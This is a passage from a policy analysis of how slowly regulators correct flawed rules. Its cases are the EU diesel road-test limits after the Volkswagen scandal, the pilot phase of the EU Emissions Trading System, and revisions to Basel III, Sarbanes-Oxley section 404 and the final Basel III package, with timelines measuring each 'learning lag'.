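On 18 September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls properly only during them. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had published road tests in 2014 in which a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

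Most of the gap in Europe did not depend on cheating software, but the scandal made the gap politically impossible to ignore. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the scandal broke, national governments agreed on binding limits for road tests.

The agreed road limits were loose. From September 2017, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. This fell to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, for new models from January 2020. The two limits applied to all other new cars from September 2019 and January 2021 respectively. Officials justified the permanent part of this allowance by the inaccuracy of portable measuring equipment, and the Commission has since cut the road limit to 1.1 times the laboratory limit for new models. In February 2016, a motion in the European Parliament to block the package as too lenient failed by 323 votes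 to 317. It would have needed 376 votes to pass.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | January 2000 | January 2011 | 132 months |
| Recognition to proposal | January 2011 | 28 October 2015 | 58 months |
| Proposal to adoption | 28 October 2015 | 20 April 2016 | 6 months |
| Adoption to application | 20 April 2016 | 1 September 2017 | 16 months |
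| Learning lag | January 2000 | 1 September 2017 | 212 months |

The lag is more than 17 years. Official evidence of the gap existed by January 2011, but it took 80 months to change the requirements for any new model and 104 months to affect every new car. If the parliamentary inquiry was right about 2004 or 2005, authorities knew about the problem for at least twelve years, long enough to call the delay lock-in. The eventual correction was an evidence-based revision, since it relied on the Joint Research Centre's work and addressed the flaw directly.

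Sunk costs and national interest explain this better than slow procedure does. Carmakers had invested heavily in diesel, and the main carmaking countries had votes on the committee of national experts that approved changes to the test. Procedure cannot be the explanation, because the Commission needed only that committee's approval, not a new law, and went from proposal to adoption in six months. Supervision was also weak, because a carmaker could choose which country's authority approved its cars, and that authority had little reason to be stricter than its neighbours.

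The correction also came too late for the more than 40 million new diesel cars registered in the EU between January 2011 and September 2017, because the new test did not apply to them.

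## What did Europe's trial period for carbon trading teach its designers?

The EU Emissions Trading System, which limits carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry, began in January 2005 with a three-year pilot phase that legislators always meant to replace. The system measured emissions from its first year, whereas the diesel rules relied for years on a laboratory test that missed most of the problem.

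### How the system works

Public authorities set a cap on the total tonnes that all the covered plants may emit. They create one allowance for each tonne and give or sell the allowances to the plants. Every spring, each plant reports its emissions for the previous year, which an outside auditor has checked, and must then hand in one allowance per tonne. In the pilot phase, the deadline for handing them in was the end of April, and a plant that fell short paid €40 for each missing allowance.

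Because plants can trade allowances, cuts tend to happen where they are cheapest. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes and receive 90 allowances. Cutting a tonne costs the first plant €10 and the second €40. If the first cuts 20 tonnes and sells its 10 spare allowances to the second at €25 each, their combined emissions fall to 180 tonnes, and the cuts cost €200. The same reduction would have cost €500 if each plant had cut 10 tonnes itself.

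Carbon trading works only if allowances are scarce. If the cap is higher than what plants would have emitted anyway, the price should fall to zero and plants have no reason to cut emissions.

The EU's cap in 2005 was the sum of the allowances in 25 national allocation plans. Each government wrote its own plan, which stated how many allowances it would create and which plants would get them. The Commission could demand changes before approving a plan.

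### Why the EU started with a trial

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, the 15 countries then in the EU had to keep their average greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 8% below the 1990 level. By 2000 emissions were rising again, governments had rejected a European carbon tax, and only the UK and Denmark were trying out emissions trading, on a small scale. The European Commission's *Green Paper on greenhouse gas emissions trading within the European Union* (2000) therefore proposed a "learning-by-doing" approach. The EU would start its own market by 2005 to prepare for international trading in 2008, according to CMS Law-Now's *Climate change and the EU* (2000).

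Legislators adopted the directive on 13 October 2003, less than 15 months before trading began. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) reports that only five governments submitted their plans on time. When the market opened, only Denmark had a working registry, the electronic system that records who owns which allowances. The Commission approved the last plan, from Greece, in June 2005.

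The directive let each government decide whether plants could carry unused pilot-phase allowances into 2008, and 23 of the 25 refused. They didn't want mistakes made in the trial to affect the years that counted toward the Kyoto targets. If a government had issued ten million allowances too many and plants had saved them, emissions after 2007 could have been ten million tonnes higher. But the restriction meant that any surplus would be worthless by the end of 2007. Ellerman and Joskow call it one of the trial's major design flaws, though it kept the surplus out of the next period.

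### What the first emissions data revealed

Carbon prices started at about €8 in January 2005 and were above €20 by the summer. Analysts attributed the rise to cold weather and to expensive natural gas, which made coal more attractive. On 21 April 2006 a trade newsletter ran a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

Four days later the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances for 2005. France and part of Belgium then also reported surpluses. The price of first-period allowances fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental managers.

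The Commission published the data for 21 countries on 15 May. Updated figures that include the countries missing at first show that plants had more allowances than they needed in both years:

| | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances given to plants (millions) | 2,091 | 2,067 |
| Verified emissions (million tonnes) | 2,010 | 2,028 |
| Surplus (millions) | 81 | 39 |
| Surplus as a share of allowances | 3.9% | 1.9% |

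The surplus over the two years was about 3%, or more if one counts the allowances that governments held back for new plants and auctions. The price recovered to about €15, began to fall again in September 2006 and was close to zero by spring 2007.

Ellerman and Joskow attribute the high early prices partly to a lack of sellers. Western European power companies were short of allowances and had to buy them. Many companies with a surplus were either small and did not bother to trade, or in eastern Europe, where some registries did not yet work. As a result, the price made allowances look scarce for more than a year, although there was no overall shortage.

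### Over-allocation or real cuts?

Campaigners accused governments of giving in to polluting industries. But a surplus of allowances doesn't prove that governments were too generous, because a plant that cut its emissions to sell allowances also has some to spare. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2006) tried to separate the two explanations using 2005 figures for 23 countries.

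They first looked at how the surplus was spread among the plants in each country. They added up the surpluses of the plants with allowances to spare, subtracted the shortfalls of the others, and divided the result by the combined surpluses, or by the combined shortfalls if the country was short overall. A ratio near +1 means almost no plant was short, which would be odd if the government had set a tight limit. Lithuania scored +1, with only three plants short and a surplus of half its allocation. Germany scored about +0.45 and the UK −0.72.

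Ellerman and Buchner suspected over-allocation only in countries that scored above +0.6. These countries had issued 29% of all allowances and needed about 24% to cover their emissions. Ellerman and Buchner estimated that governments had over-allocated at most the remaining 5%, or about 100 million allowances, in 2005. The estimate is rough because the cut-off is a judgement and a country where every plant had cut its emissions would also score near +1.

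They also estimated what plants would have emitted without the market. Their baseline, from roughly 2002, was about 2.08 billion tonnes. The economy had grown since then, and carbon efficiency was improving more slowly than in the 1990s, so they assumed that emissions would have risen by 1% to 2% a year. That gives 2.14 to 2.21 billion tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were 2.01 billion, which implies a cut of 130 to 200 million tonnes.

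The baseline was unreliable, however, because firms had supplied the figures in a hurry, knowing that their free allowances would depend on them. Ellerman and Buchner therefore calculated that firms would have had to inflate their figures by 5% in western Europe and 12% in the east to account for the whole apparent cut. They thought both unlikely, though 12% is easier to believe because they also describe the eastern data as poor. They concluded that the true cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes.

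Later research supports the lower half of that range. Ellerman and Joskow cite one estimate of cuts of 50 to 100 million tonnes in each of the first two years, and a simulation of the power sector alone that found cuts of 88 million in 2005 and 59 million in 2006. So governments probably issued too many allowances and plants probably also cut emissions, although nobody could measure either effect precisely.

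### A fast correction and a slow one

The Commission used the new data almost immediately. In its *Assessment of national allocation plans*, published on 29 November 2006, it calculated each country's maximum cap for 2008 to 2012 from its verified 2005 emissions, adjusted for expected growth and improvements in carbon efficiency. A hypothetical country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005, expected 10% growth and was likely to emit 15% less per unit of output would get a cap of 100 × 1.10 × 0.85, or 93.5 million tonnes a year.

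That day the Commission ruled on ten plans and cut nine of them by a total of 46.86 million tonnes a year (Smith 2006, in the newspaper European Voice). Germany had proposed 482 million tonnes in June and lowered this to 465 million a few days before the decision (German Federal Environment Ministry, *Germany tightens up its national climate protection programme*, 2006). The Commission allowed it 453 million.

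By late 2007 the European Commission had fixed the total at 2.08 billion allowances a year, more than 10% below what governments had proposed. That figure may overstate how strict the cap was, since a government that expects a cut can start with a high bid. Past emissions are a better baseline. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) puts the new cap 6.5% below 2005 emissions, allowing for the plants that joined later.

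The verified data seem to have strengthened the Commission's position. For the pilot phase, when it had no such data, it cut the plans by 290 million allowances over three years, only about 4% of what governments had asked for. But nine governments, most of them in eastern Europe, challenged their new caps in court, and in 2009 EU judges annulled the Commission's decisions on Poland and Estonia.

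A deeper fault was that each government set its own cap. A generous cap helped a country's own industry, while the resulting fall in the carbon price was spread across the whole EU. In its impact assessment, the Commission compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

The directive's review clause required the Commission to report on how the system was working. According to the European Parliament's summary of that report, *Scheme for greenhouse gas emission allowance trading within the Community* (2006), the Commission said in November 2006 that it would explore a single EU cap, and that any change to the directive should wait until 2013 so that the rules stayed stable and predictable. It proposed the single cap in January 2008, and legislators adopted it in April 2009.

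| Interval (months, rounded) | Caps too high | Caps set by each government |
|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | 16 (to May 2006) | 22 (to November 2006) |
| Recognition to proposal | 7 (to November 2006) | 14 (to January 2008) |
| Proposal to adoption | 0 | 15 (to April 2009) |
| Adoption to application | 13 (to January 2008) | 44 (to January 2013) |
| Learning lag | 36 | 96 |

Both changes were revisions based on evidence. The left-hand column uses the date of the first ten decisions, which the Commission could make without a new law. The lag could hardly have been shorter than 36 months, because the directive did not allow governments to change allocations during a trading period.

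Lawmaking took only 15 months, so it explains little of the longer lag. Nearly half of the lag came after adoption, because the EU had promised plants stable rules until the end of 2012. The pilot phase was also too short to inform a redesign for 2008. Governments had to submit their new plans by the end of June 2006, about six weeks after the Commission published the first full set of emissions data, which left enough time to correct the caps but far too little to change who set them.

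### Free allowances and the surplus after 2008

Governments gave away nearly all the allowances in the pilot phase and auctioned only 0.13% of them. A power company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so in a competitive market it adds the allowance's value to its price, even if it got the allowance for free. Many people had expected that free allowances would not affect electricity prices. Ellerman and Joskow cite a study of Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands in early 2005, which found that power companies had passed on 40% to 70% of the carbon cost. They add that much of the rise in electricity prices came from more expensive fuel.

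Free allowances also distorted investment. The Commission found that a plant usually lost its allowances if it closed, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running. In most countries, a new coal plant received more allowances than a new gas plant.

Legislators ended free allowances for most power companies from 2013, a lag of 96 months. They acted much more slowly on industries such as steel and cement because they feared that production would move abroad. They waited until 2023 to adopt a schedule for ending free allowances for those industries by 2034, alongside a carbon charge on imports.

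The hardest lesson came after the trial, when a cap set with good data still left a large surplus of allowances. In 2008 Ellerman and Joskow did not expect over-allocation to be a problem in the second period, because the Commission now had good data and plants could save unused allowances for after 2012. But they pointed out that weather, growth and other factors can move emissions by 5% to 10%, and the new cap was only about 6% below 2005 emissions. When the financial crisis cut industrial output, emissions fell well below the cap. Plants also used large numbers of cheap credits from projects outside the EU. By 2013 the surplus was about two billion allowances, roughly a year's worth, and the price had fallen below €5.

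Because plants could now carry allowances forward, the price did not fall to zero as it had in 2007, but the surplus also carried over into the third period. The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, which delayed the problem more than it corrected it. It then created the market stability reserve, which holds back part of the next auctions when more than 833 million allowances are in circulation and releases some when there are fewer than 400 million.

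Since January 2005, the supply of allowances had not responded to demand, a fault that the reserve corrects. The Commission acknowledged a large structural surplus in November 2012 and proposed the reserve in January 2014. The reserve became law in October 2015 and began to work in January 2019. The learning lag, counted from January 2005, is therefore 168 months. The pilot phase had shown how quickly a surplus could make the price collapse, but its designers blamed this mainly on poor data. The economy also grew during the trial, so the pilot did not show the effect of a recession.

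### Did the trial teach more than waiting would have?

If the EU had made its 2003 directive binding only in 2008, governments would have set their first caps from data that firms had volunteered, because nobody had verified emissions plant by plant before 2005. The likely result would have been a similar surplus of allowances, but in the years that counted for Kyoto. The Commission got figures it could use against governments only because firms had a legal duty to report, backed by auditors and a fine for missing allowances. The trial also showed which registries did not work and which plants would not sell their allowances.

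Expiring allowances also made the first design easier to replace, in terms of the sunk-cost model described earlier, because nobody held pilot-phase allowances that a tighter cap could devalue.

The trial showed how many tonnes Europe's plants emitted, which the Commission needed to know to cut the plans and which theory could not supply. Economists already knew most of the other lessons. The theory behind the higher electricity prices was standard, and governments' interest in generous caps was easy to foresee. Prices had also dropped after the first data came out in the US market for sulphur dioxide allowances, which opened in 1995. There is a stronger case that the EU did not need the trial to learn about free allocation, because it could have auctioned more allowances from the start. However, Ellerman and Joskow argue that free allowances made the scheme politically possible, and Ifri's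 *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (2007), an editorial from a French research institute, makes the same argument.

The carbon price was high for the first 16 months of the trial, so the other complaint, that the trial wasted three years on a weak price, is only partly right. The price then fell, and by September 2007 an allowance cost about ten cents. The Commission conceded that prices that low were unlikely to cause new emissions cuts and that the lack of scarcity had hurt the EU's credibility abroad. But allowances for 2008 stayed near €20 throughout, so a firm planning a new power station still had to account for a carbon price. If the EU had waited until 2008, there would have been no carbon price at all before then.

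The EU could have learned the same lesson sooner if it had published emissions every quarter, as the US did for its sulphur market, instead of once a year. Governments might then have seen the surplus in 2005, perhaps a year before they had to submit their next plans.

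## Did the phase-in of financial reforms lead regulators to correct them?

Europe's carbon market produced reliable emissions data only after the law applied to real plants. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators instead published a new rule four years before it applied and had banks calculate how they would score under it.

### What Basel III requires

Basel III is a set of international standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed in December 2010. The Committee cannot pass laws, so each member country writes the standards into its own rules. To correct a standard, the Committee must agree on the change and each country must then adopt it.

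The best-known standards concern capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The minimum is a share of risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count in full and safer ones only in part. A bank with €60 billion in loans after weighting needs common equity, the strongest kind of capital, worth 4.5% of that, or €2.7 billion. An extra buffer of 2.5% brings the total to €4.2 billion.

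The Committee phased in these levels over six years, and it later gave a new liquidity rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, a matching schedule:

| From 1 January | Common equity minimum | Extra buffer | Liquidity coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | – |
| 2014 | 4.0% | – | – |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 60% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 70% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 90% |
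| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Each step took effect on a scheduled date, and none depended on a study of how banks had coped so far. The schedule gave banks time to adjust but did not require regulators to learn from the phase-in, and they learned through other arrangements.

### The liquidity coverage ratio

A bank can have plenty of capital and still fail because it runs out of cash. In 2007 and 2008 several banks did, when lenders refused to renew short-term loans. The liquidity coverage ratio tests whether a bank could survive 30 days of such stress:

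liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days

High-quality liquid assets are things a bank can turn into cash quickly, such as central bank reserves and government bonds. To calculate its net outflows, the bank applies a fixed percentage to each kind of funding, for example 5% to ordinary insured savings, and subtracts the cash it expects to receive. Its high-quality liquid assets must equal at least 100% of those net outflows.

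These percentages determine how strict the rule is, and in 2010 nobody had good data on all of them. The Committee therefore took an approach close to planned adaptation. It began an observation period in 2011, four years before the rule was due to take effect, and promised to make any revisions by mid-2013. Banks reported what their ratios would have been, and the Committee published the totals.

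The Committee's first study found that 263 banks would have been €1.73 trillion short of liquid assets at the end of 2009. At the end of 2011, a somewhat different group of 209 banks was still about €1.8 trillion short, and the large international banks in that group had an average ratio of 91%.

### Data, lobbying and the 2013 revision

On 6 January 2013 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee approved a looser version. They widened the range of assets that count as liquid, lowered some of the assumed outflows and introduced the gradual rise from 60% to 100%, according to *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard* (2013), published by the BIS, a bank for central banks that hosts the Committee. Banks could now count some shares, lower-rated company bonds and mortgage-backed securities, at a discount to their market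 value and up to 15% of their total liquid assets.

The lower outflow rates could make a large difference. A bank might, for example, have €20 billion of uninsured deposits from ordinary companies, €10 billion of emergency credit lines promised to those companies, and €12.5 billion of liquid assets.

| | 2010 rate | 2010 outflow | 2013 rate | 2013 outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company deposits, €20 billion | 75% | €15 billion | 40% | €8 billion |
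| Emergency credit lines, €10 billion | 100% | €10 billion | 30% | €3 billion |
| Total outflow | | €25 billion | | €11 billion |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | | 50% | | 114% |

The bank goes from failing badly to passing without holding any more government bonds. The example exaggerates the effect because it includes only items whose rates the Committee cut sharply. But Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the group, said that some 200 large banks already averaged about 125% under the new definitions.

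Banks had pushed for this change, criticising the 2010 version as too strict, and in 2011 the Committee announced that it would revisit the rule, according to Mondaq's *Liquidity coverage ratio*. A Bloomberg report, *Banks win watered down liquidity rule* (2013), says that Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, also pushed for changes because he feared that the rule would choke lending between banks. King called the result "a compromise between competing views from around the world".

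The governors gave different reasons for different parts of the package. They appealed to evidence for the new outflow rates, saying these better reflected "actual experience in times of stress", but their announcement gave no figures. They justified the gradual start by the need to keep banks lending. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Bank Liquidity Requirements* (2013) likewise gives the economic recovery as the reason for the longer timetable. *New Basel Committee agreement on LCR*, a notice from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, points out that the basic structure and the January 2015 start date did not change.

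The lower rates can count as an evidence-based revision, though with some doubt. The monitoring data showed how far banks were from complying, but a shortfall of €1.8 trillion could equally mean that the rule was too strict or that banks held too little cash. Only records of past bank runs could show which was true. The gradual steps deferred the full requirement by four years, which was longer than some countries needed. The United States required 100% from January 2017 and the EU from January 2018.

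Regulators revised the rule 25 months after adopting it, before it bound anyone, so the learning lag measured from the first binding stage was zero. An observation period can thus spare firms from building systems around a design that regulators are about to replace, but it cannot show how depositors and banks will behave once the rule is in force or in the next crisis.

In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. Most of that money was uninsured company deposits. The 2013 version of the liquidity coverage ratio assumes that 40% of such deposits leave over a month. US regulators had exempted banks like Silicon Valley Bank from the ratio in 2019, so its collapse was not a failure of the rule itself. But it suggests that experience from the previous crisis was a poor guide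 to how fast customers who could move money from their phones would withdraw it.

### The Financial Stability Board's evaluations

By 2017 most of the reforms had been in force long enough to study. That July the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published a common method for evaluating them. Evaluators would examine whether a reform had achieved its aim, how well it worked alongside other reforms, and whether it had side effects. The FSB (2017) had picked the incentives to clear derivatives centrally as one of the first subjects and promised results in late 2018. Later evaluations covered infrastructure finance, lending to small businesses, banks that are "too big to fail" and securitisation.

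The FSB cannot change any rule. It passes its findings to the standard-setting bodies, which decide what to do. The FSB said that its findings might provide "a basis for fine-tuning post-crisis reforms" but that this did not imply scaling them back, according to Finance Magnates' *G20 Reforms are Limiting the Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*.

### From a study of clearing to a new leverage ratio

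A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Before 2008 most banks and their customers traded derivatives directly with each other, so when Lehman Brothers failed nobody knew who would lose money or how much. The G20 governments responded by pushing standardised contracts into central clearing. A clearing house steps between the two sides, guarantees payment to each, and collects collateral, called margin, from both.

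Most customers, such as pension funds, cannot join a clearing house, so they clear trades through a member bank, which guarantees their payments. This arrangement brought central clearing into conflict with another reform, the Basel III leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, with no weighting for risk. Regulators wanted the ratio to be crude, as a backstop in case banks got their risk weights wrong. But a bank could not deduct the margin its customer had posted to cover losses when it calculated its exposure to a cleared trade. It therefore had to hold capital against a risk that was already mostly covered, which gave it a reason to stop offering the service.

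The effect of the correction is easiest to see in the formula. Ignoring payments already due, the Committee's standard measure of exposure on a derivative is

exposure = 1.4 × *m* × *A*

where *A* is an amount for how far the contract might move and *m* is a multiplier that falls as the margin rises. For a contract with a current value of zero and margin *C*, *m* = 0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−*C* / 1.9*A*). In the version of the leverage ratio that the Committee agreed in 2017, *m* was fixed at 1. If *A* is €10 million, the exposure is then €14 million and the bank needs €420,000 of capital. The correction allows the bank to count the customer's margin. With margin of €8 million, *m* falls to about 0.67, the exposure to €9.4 million and the capital to about €283,000. The relief is about a third, even though the margin equals four fifths of *A*.

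The FSB and three standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee, published draft findings in August 2018. A&O Shearman's *Global Bodies Consult on Incentives to Centrally Clear OTC Derivatives* reports that they found a small number of bank-affiliated firms provided most client clearing, and that some reforms might discourage banks from offering it. They also found that market liquidity and other factors outside regulation mattered. The final report, the FSB's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), followed on 19 November.

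In October 2018 the Basel Committee consulted on changing the leverage ratio, with comments due by 16 January 2019. Markets Media's *Basel consults on client cleared derivatives leverage* reports that the Committee asked, among other things, whether banks should have to keep the customer's margin separate from their own money to qualify for the new treatment. The final version, the Committee's *Leverage ratio treatment of client cleared derivatives* (2019), includes that condition for initial margin, the deposit that covers possible future losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes leverage ratio treatment of client cleared derivatives* (2019) reports that the change followed an evaluation of the ratio's effect on client clearing, together with data on banks' exposures.

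| Interval (months, rounded) | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | 1 January 2018 | 7 August 2018 | 7 |
| Recognition to proposal | 7 August 2018 | 18 October 2018 | 2 |
| Proposal to adoption | 18 October 2018 | 26 June 2019 | 8 |
| Adoption to application | 26 June 2019 | 1 January 2023 | 42 |
| Learning lag | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2023 | 60 |

Under the Basel timetable, the correction was due to apply in January 2022, but regulators delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. National regulators could act sooner, and the United States let banks use the new treatment from April 2020.

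This evidence-based revision was adopted 18 months after the first binding stage, but that interval partly overstates how fast regulators learned, because people had known about the problem for years. The futures industry's trade association, the FIA (2019), said it had urged regulators to act "for many years". In the *Giancarlo Statement on Basel Committee Agreement* (2019), the chairman of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, welcomed the change and traced the concern back to a predecessor, Timothy Massad, who had left office in January 2017, a year before the ratio became binding. The evaluation gave the Committee an official reason to accept an argument that until then had come mostly from firms that stood to gain and from a regulator whose job was to promote clearing.

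On the same day, the Basel Committee (2019) changed the disclosure requirements to discourage window-dressing. Some banks were shrinking their exposures just before the reporting dates for the ratio and expanding them again afterwards. Regulators would not easily have found this during an observation period, since banks have little to gain by improving a ratio that does not yet have consequences.

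### Section 404 and the small companies that never complied

A US rule on company accounts offers a contrast. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether their company's internal controls, such as checks on who may approve a payment, are good enough to keep its accounts reliable. An outside auditor must also attest to the controls.

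The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, phased the rule in by size. Companies whose outside shareholders held at least $75 million of shares had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. Smaller companies were to follow five months later, but the SEC kept moving the date for the auditor's part:

| SEC decision | Attestation starts for financial years ending on or after |
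|---|---|
| June 2003 (original rule) | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |

On 21 July 2010, before any small company had to file an attestation, Congress permanently exempted them all in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The 2005 deadline had by then been postponed six times, and small companies that had hired auditors early to meet it had wasted their money.

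For the larger companies, regulators did learn. By May 2005 the SEC and the board that oversees auditors had conceded that auditors were checking far too much. The board drew on its inspections of first-year audits to write a shorter standard, which it proposed in December 2006 and applied from November 2007. The revision was clearly based on evidence, and the learning lag was 36 months.

The $75 million line also let researchers measure costs. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), the finance scholar Peter Iliev compared companies just above the line, which had to comply in 2004, with similar ones just below it, much as Greenstone did with hazardous waste sites. Because companies could keep themselves below the line, as some livestock operations seem to have done, Iliev also used share values from 2002, before the SEC had decided how section 404 would treat small companies.

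The study found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the cutoff, adding about $700,000 in the first year. Affected companies reported earnings more cautiously, as Congress had wanted, but their market value fell overall. Iliev concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits for small companies.

The exemption is consistent with that conclusion, but it is hard to show that the conclusion led to it. Iliev measured mainly the first year, under the auditing standard that regulators replaced in 2007. A September 2009 study by SEC staff found that average compliance costs had fallen by about a fifth since that reform, which weakened the case for an exemption just as Congress was considering one. Congress also acted in an odd order, exempting companies below $75 million in the same law that told the SEC to study those between $75 million and $250 million. In 2011 the SEC's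 staff recommended keeping the attestation for the larger companies it had studied.

The exemption is best classed as a revision without new evidence, though a less clear one than the repeal of the shower-head limit, because studies of the costs did exist. But nobody had evidence from the exempted companies themselves, because six deferrals meant that the regulator never saw an attestation from them under the cheaper 2007 standard.

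### The final Basel III package

The Basel Committee completed Basel III in December 2017 with a package that limits how far banks can lower their capital by using their own risk models. Its central piece is the output floor. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives €60 billion, the bank must eventually use at least €72.5 billion. The package was due to start in January 2022, and the Committee put it back a year because of the pandemic. Nearly four years after that second date, the three largest Western banking jurisdictions stand in different places:

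| | Most of the package | Rules on trading |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with most of the effect softened until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Due in January 2027 | Standard method in 2027, banks' own models in 2028 |
| US | Federal Reserve expects a final vote in December 2026 | No start date in the March 2026 proposal |

Most of the argument is about capital rules for trading. The 2008 crisis had shown that banks held too little capital against falls in the prices of the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The Committee adopted a new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in January 2016. In December 2017 its overseers identified technical problems with the calibration and ordered a review. The Committee published the final version in January 2019, so, as with the liquidity ratio, it corrected the design before it became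 binding.

### Europe waits for America

At first, EU banks only reported their figures under the trading rules. The rules were to set actual capital requirements from January 2025, but the Commission postponed this by delegated act to January 2026 and then to January 2027, which used up the two years of delay that the law allowed.

These are only deferrals, and the reason had little to do with how the rules worked. The law lets the Commission postpone or temporarily adjust the trading rules if other countries deviate from the international standard. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan had already applied the standard by mid-2024, but the United States had not said clearly when or how it would.

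The Commission could not postpone the rules again, so on 4 June 2026 it used its power to adjust them instead. The adjustments are due to apply for three years from January 2027. The most important is an optional multiplier that offsets the increase for any bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules. It is specific to each bank and recalculated every three months. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called this a delay, which is a fair description for the banks that would have lost from the rules, even though the rules formally start in 2027.

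Other parts of the act do respond to experience. To use its own model, a trading desk must pass a test that compares the profits and losses its risk model explains with those the desk records. The Commission found that several desks had failed for reasons that may have had nothing to do with bad models, so for three years supervisors will use the test only for monitoring. Banks must also hold extra capital for risks whose prices they observe too rarely to model. This charge was larger than expected, partly because so few banks worldwide had adopted models that data vendors had little reason to build the price databases banks needed. The Commission cut the number of observations required. It also adjusted the treatment of EU carbon allowances, citing quantitative research on how their prices move together.

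One delegated act therefore contains both a disguised deferral and several small evidence-based revisions, all temporary. These measures may not achieve much. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The Commission had already planned permanent changes to keep up with the United States, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Commission was still working on these changes and seemed likely to drop a rebate for banks that use the standard method.

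### The United States starts again

In July 2023, US regulators proposed their version of the final package, which went beyond the Basel standard and would have raised capital requirements considerably. Banks campaigned hard against it. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes its failure to opposition from Congress, the industry and governors of the Federal Reserve itself.

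On 19 March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement that would modestly reduce requirements for large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), a decade of experience had shown that they could improve parts of the framework without making banks less safe. They also published some of the data behind the plan. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* called the package a major win for Wall Street and linked it to President Trump's deregulatory drive.

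Both accounts are partly right. The extra capital that the largest banks must hold depends partly on measures taken at the end of the year, which banks can temporarily reduce. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace some of these with averages over the year, a fix similar to the one the Basel Committee made to the leverage ratio in 2019. It would also update the formula automatically for inflation and economic growth, so that regulators would not need a new rule each time. These changes respond to known flaws in a rule that already binds banks. The shift from proposing a large overall increase in capital requirements in 2023 to proposing a small cut in 2026 is harder to attribute to evidence, because neither version had applied to any American bank and the biggest change between the two proposals was in who was in charge.

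Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal had no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money to prepare without one. The cycle of expected delay could therefore start before regulators set a date.

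### Britain in the middle

The UK has postponed its start date several times, most recently to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. It separated the rules for banks' own trading models from the rest and delayed them by another year. In April 2026, British officials were reviewing the American and European proposals before settling those rules (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). By September, they were finding it difficult to match the American changes, many of which were small but together made using models more attractive in the United States (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*).

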